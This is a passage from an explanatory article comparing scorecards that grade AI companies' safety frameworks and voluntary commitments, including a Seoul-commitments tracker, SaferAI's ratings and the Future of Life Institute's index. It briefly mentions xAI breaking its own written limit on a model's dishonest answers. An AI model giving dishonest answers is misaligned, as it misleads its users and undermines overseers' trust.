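People who follow AI safety closely have paid the tracker more attention. It appears on at least two short lists of websites that monitor AI companies, both posted on AI safety forums. The other entries are mostly the scorecards described below. One writer thought the tracker was the most relevant of The Midas Project's several sites. The other was collecting examples for a grant application to build similar trackers for the European Union's code of practice.

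The tracker's only press coverage appears to be The Midas Project's own press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reposted. Three months later, TechCrunch covered the group's separate complaint about xAI's missed deadline. No graded company seems to have responded publicly to its grade. Other scorecards got more attention. Semafor covered one in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and Axios covered another in July 2026.

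Researchers have mostly relied on other sources too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reported that eight of the twenty signatories had published no framework, and cited METR for the count. That number fits the tracker's result, since it equals the six companies that failed plus 01.ai and MiniMax, which signed later. METR's list may be easier to cite because it has no grades to dispute.

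### What the other scorecards measure

The scorecard most similar to the tracker covers an older set of promises. In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company advances AI safety research and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company got a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question described.

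The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) used the study as its example of companies keeping voluntary commitments inconsistently. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and all except Meta also got a full pass from the tracker.

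SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well a company's framework would manage risk. In July 2025 it published ratings of twelve companies, which a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute summed up as "weak to very weak" across the board. SaferAI published the full study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in December and revised it in March 2026. The study compares the frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest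 standard.

Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Because nuclear power might be an unfair yardstick for a young industry, Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that matched all of those scores would get 51%, almost three times the median. At least one company has already accepted each of the practices involved, though this doesn't prove that one company could adopt them all at once. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median was 20%. In risk analysis they would score only 28%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do it well.

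The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including test results for their current models, whistleblower protections, and plans for controlling AI systems more capable than people. Seven outside experts review the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know best. In July 2026 Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator concerns the Seoul commitments, but it is one of ten in its domain, so breaking them would lower a company's overall grade only slightly.

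Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch also scored companies on a broad range of safety practices. He last updated it in September 2025, so its scores are no longer current.

The table compares the tracker's verdicts with SaferAI's scores and the Future of Life Institute's overall grades. It leaves out IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, which neither of those two organizations graded.

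| Company | Tracker, February 2025 | SaferAI study | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fulfilled | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Fulfilled | 33% | C |
| G42 | Fulfilled | 24% | Not graded |
| Google | Fulfilled | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Fulfilled | 18% | Not graded |
| Microsoft | Fulfilled | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | Partly fulfilled | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Partly fulfilled | 16% | F |
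| Naver | Partly fulfilled | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | Partly fulfilled | 8% | Not graded |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | Not fulfilled | Not graded | D- |
| Mistral AI | Not fulfilled | Not graded | F |

The tracker and SaferAI rank the companies in much the same order, even though SaferAI scored later versions of some frameworks. The only exception is Meta, which SaferAI scored at 21%, higher than three companies that got full passes from the tracker. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing how specific disasters might unfold, and marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also looked at companies' research and other conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

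The Future of Life Institute's grades differ more. Z.ai, which has no framework, finished above xAI, which has one. The reviewers said Z.ai's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation, and they criticised xAI for having no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. On frameworks alone, xAI did slightly better than Z.ai.

The scorecards are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. All the graders also read many of the same company documents.

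### How a kept promise can earn 18%

The tracker and SaferAI differ most clearly on Amazon, G42 and Microsoft. The tracker gave all three full passes, while SaferAI gave them 18%, 24% and 18%, on a scale where even Anthropic's 34% was poor.

Microsoft's lowest mark was 7%, for identifying risks. SaferAI's criteria there include whether a company looks for dangers that nobody has listed yet, explains why it left some risks out, and traces the steps by which a model could cause harm. The Seoul signatories promised to assess their models' risks and set thresholds, but not to search for unknown dangers. On governance, they promised to assign roles and responsibilities, while SaferAI also looks for a senior executive in charge of risk, internal auditors and board oversight. Only Anthropic had documented anything like such an executive role, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal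 audit.

So a company could do everything it promised in Seoul without meeting many of SaferAI's criteria. Similarly, a restaurant that promises to publish its hygiene rules by February keeps its promise by publishing them on time, even if an inspector thinks the rules are poor.

Both standards cover thresholds, though, and there it is harder to say that both graders are right. SaferAI found that companies often defined their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" and gave no measurable conditions. The tracker's verdicts and SaferAI's scores are compatible only if such vague thresholds satisfy the Seoul commitment.

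SaferAI was more generous than the tracker on the narrower question of which companies kept the promise to publish. Stelling and colleagues count all twelve companies with a framework, including Cohere and Naver, as having kept the promise. Their list of six companies that broke it differs from the tracker's six. It includes 01.ai and MiniMax, and omits IBM and Samsung without giving a reason.

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third. SaferAI disclosed this and published a quotation and its reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

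### The case against grading from documents

Any scorecard with weights depends on somebody's opinion of what matters. SaferAI chose its own weights, while the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator counts and keeps the individual grades confidential. Some of the institute's indicators are also contentious. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another concerns military work, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the panel's view of it is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe.

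The best way for graders to answer critics is to show how they reached their scores. Critics who dislike SaferAI's weights, for example, can apply their own to its 780 individual scores. Wang and colleagues reduced the role of opinion by asking yes-or-no questions, although their method gives the same point to a thin effort and a thorough one. The tracker gives letter grades without itemized scores or yes-or-no questions, though Johnston presented them as one person's opinion.

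A more serious worry is that scorecards reward companies for what they write rather than what they do. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may", so a company can raise its score by promising more, even if it doesn't intend to keep the promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make strong written commitments but don't follow through well, and give Grok 4's missing safety report as an example. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, so a company could get credit for a threshold set so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it.

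One response is to grade conduct as well, as the Future of Life Institute does and as Johnston tried to do where there was evidence. SaferAI did something similar in 2024 by counting research papers and safety reports, but later stopped because this favoured companies that publish a lot. The other response is that paperwork is useful too. Outsiders could catch xAI breaking its limit on dishonest answers only because xAI had written the limit down. A scorecard that pushes companies to make precise promises makes later breaches easier to spot, if somebody keeps checking for them.

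A scorecard describes a company's document on one date, but companies keep editing their documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of companies' frameworks and checked whether each company identified the changes in its own changelog or announcement. In 64% of the cases where the meaning changed, the company did not fully identify the change, and in 30% it did not mention the change at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person repeated it independently. Zhu describes Watchtower as the closest earlier effort to record such edits. Anthropic has made its edits easier for outsiders to track by publishing marked-up copies of its policy since version 2.2.

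The last objection, that a company may do excellent work it doesn't publish, is a real problem for the White House study. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies in that study had not promised to publish anything, and some had good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. The 17% score is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of security. Wang and colleagues answer that companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish, and could probably reveal more without harming their business or security. The objection is much weaker against the tracker's compliance verdicts, because the companies it grades had promised to publish a framework.

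Asking companies directly helps only a little. The Future of Life Institute sent all nine companies a survey in 2026 and got five replies. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer. The institute also cannot verify what companies tell it. A company may cooperate with one kind of scrutiny while avoiding another. IBM, for example, has no safety framework, but it was one of seven companies that submitted their own reports for Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

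Auditors with access to a company's internal records could settle much of this. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. This is another voluntary promise with a deadline, and it covers only five of the sixteen companies the tracker graded. The audits will help outside graders only if their findings become public.
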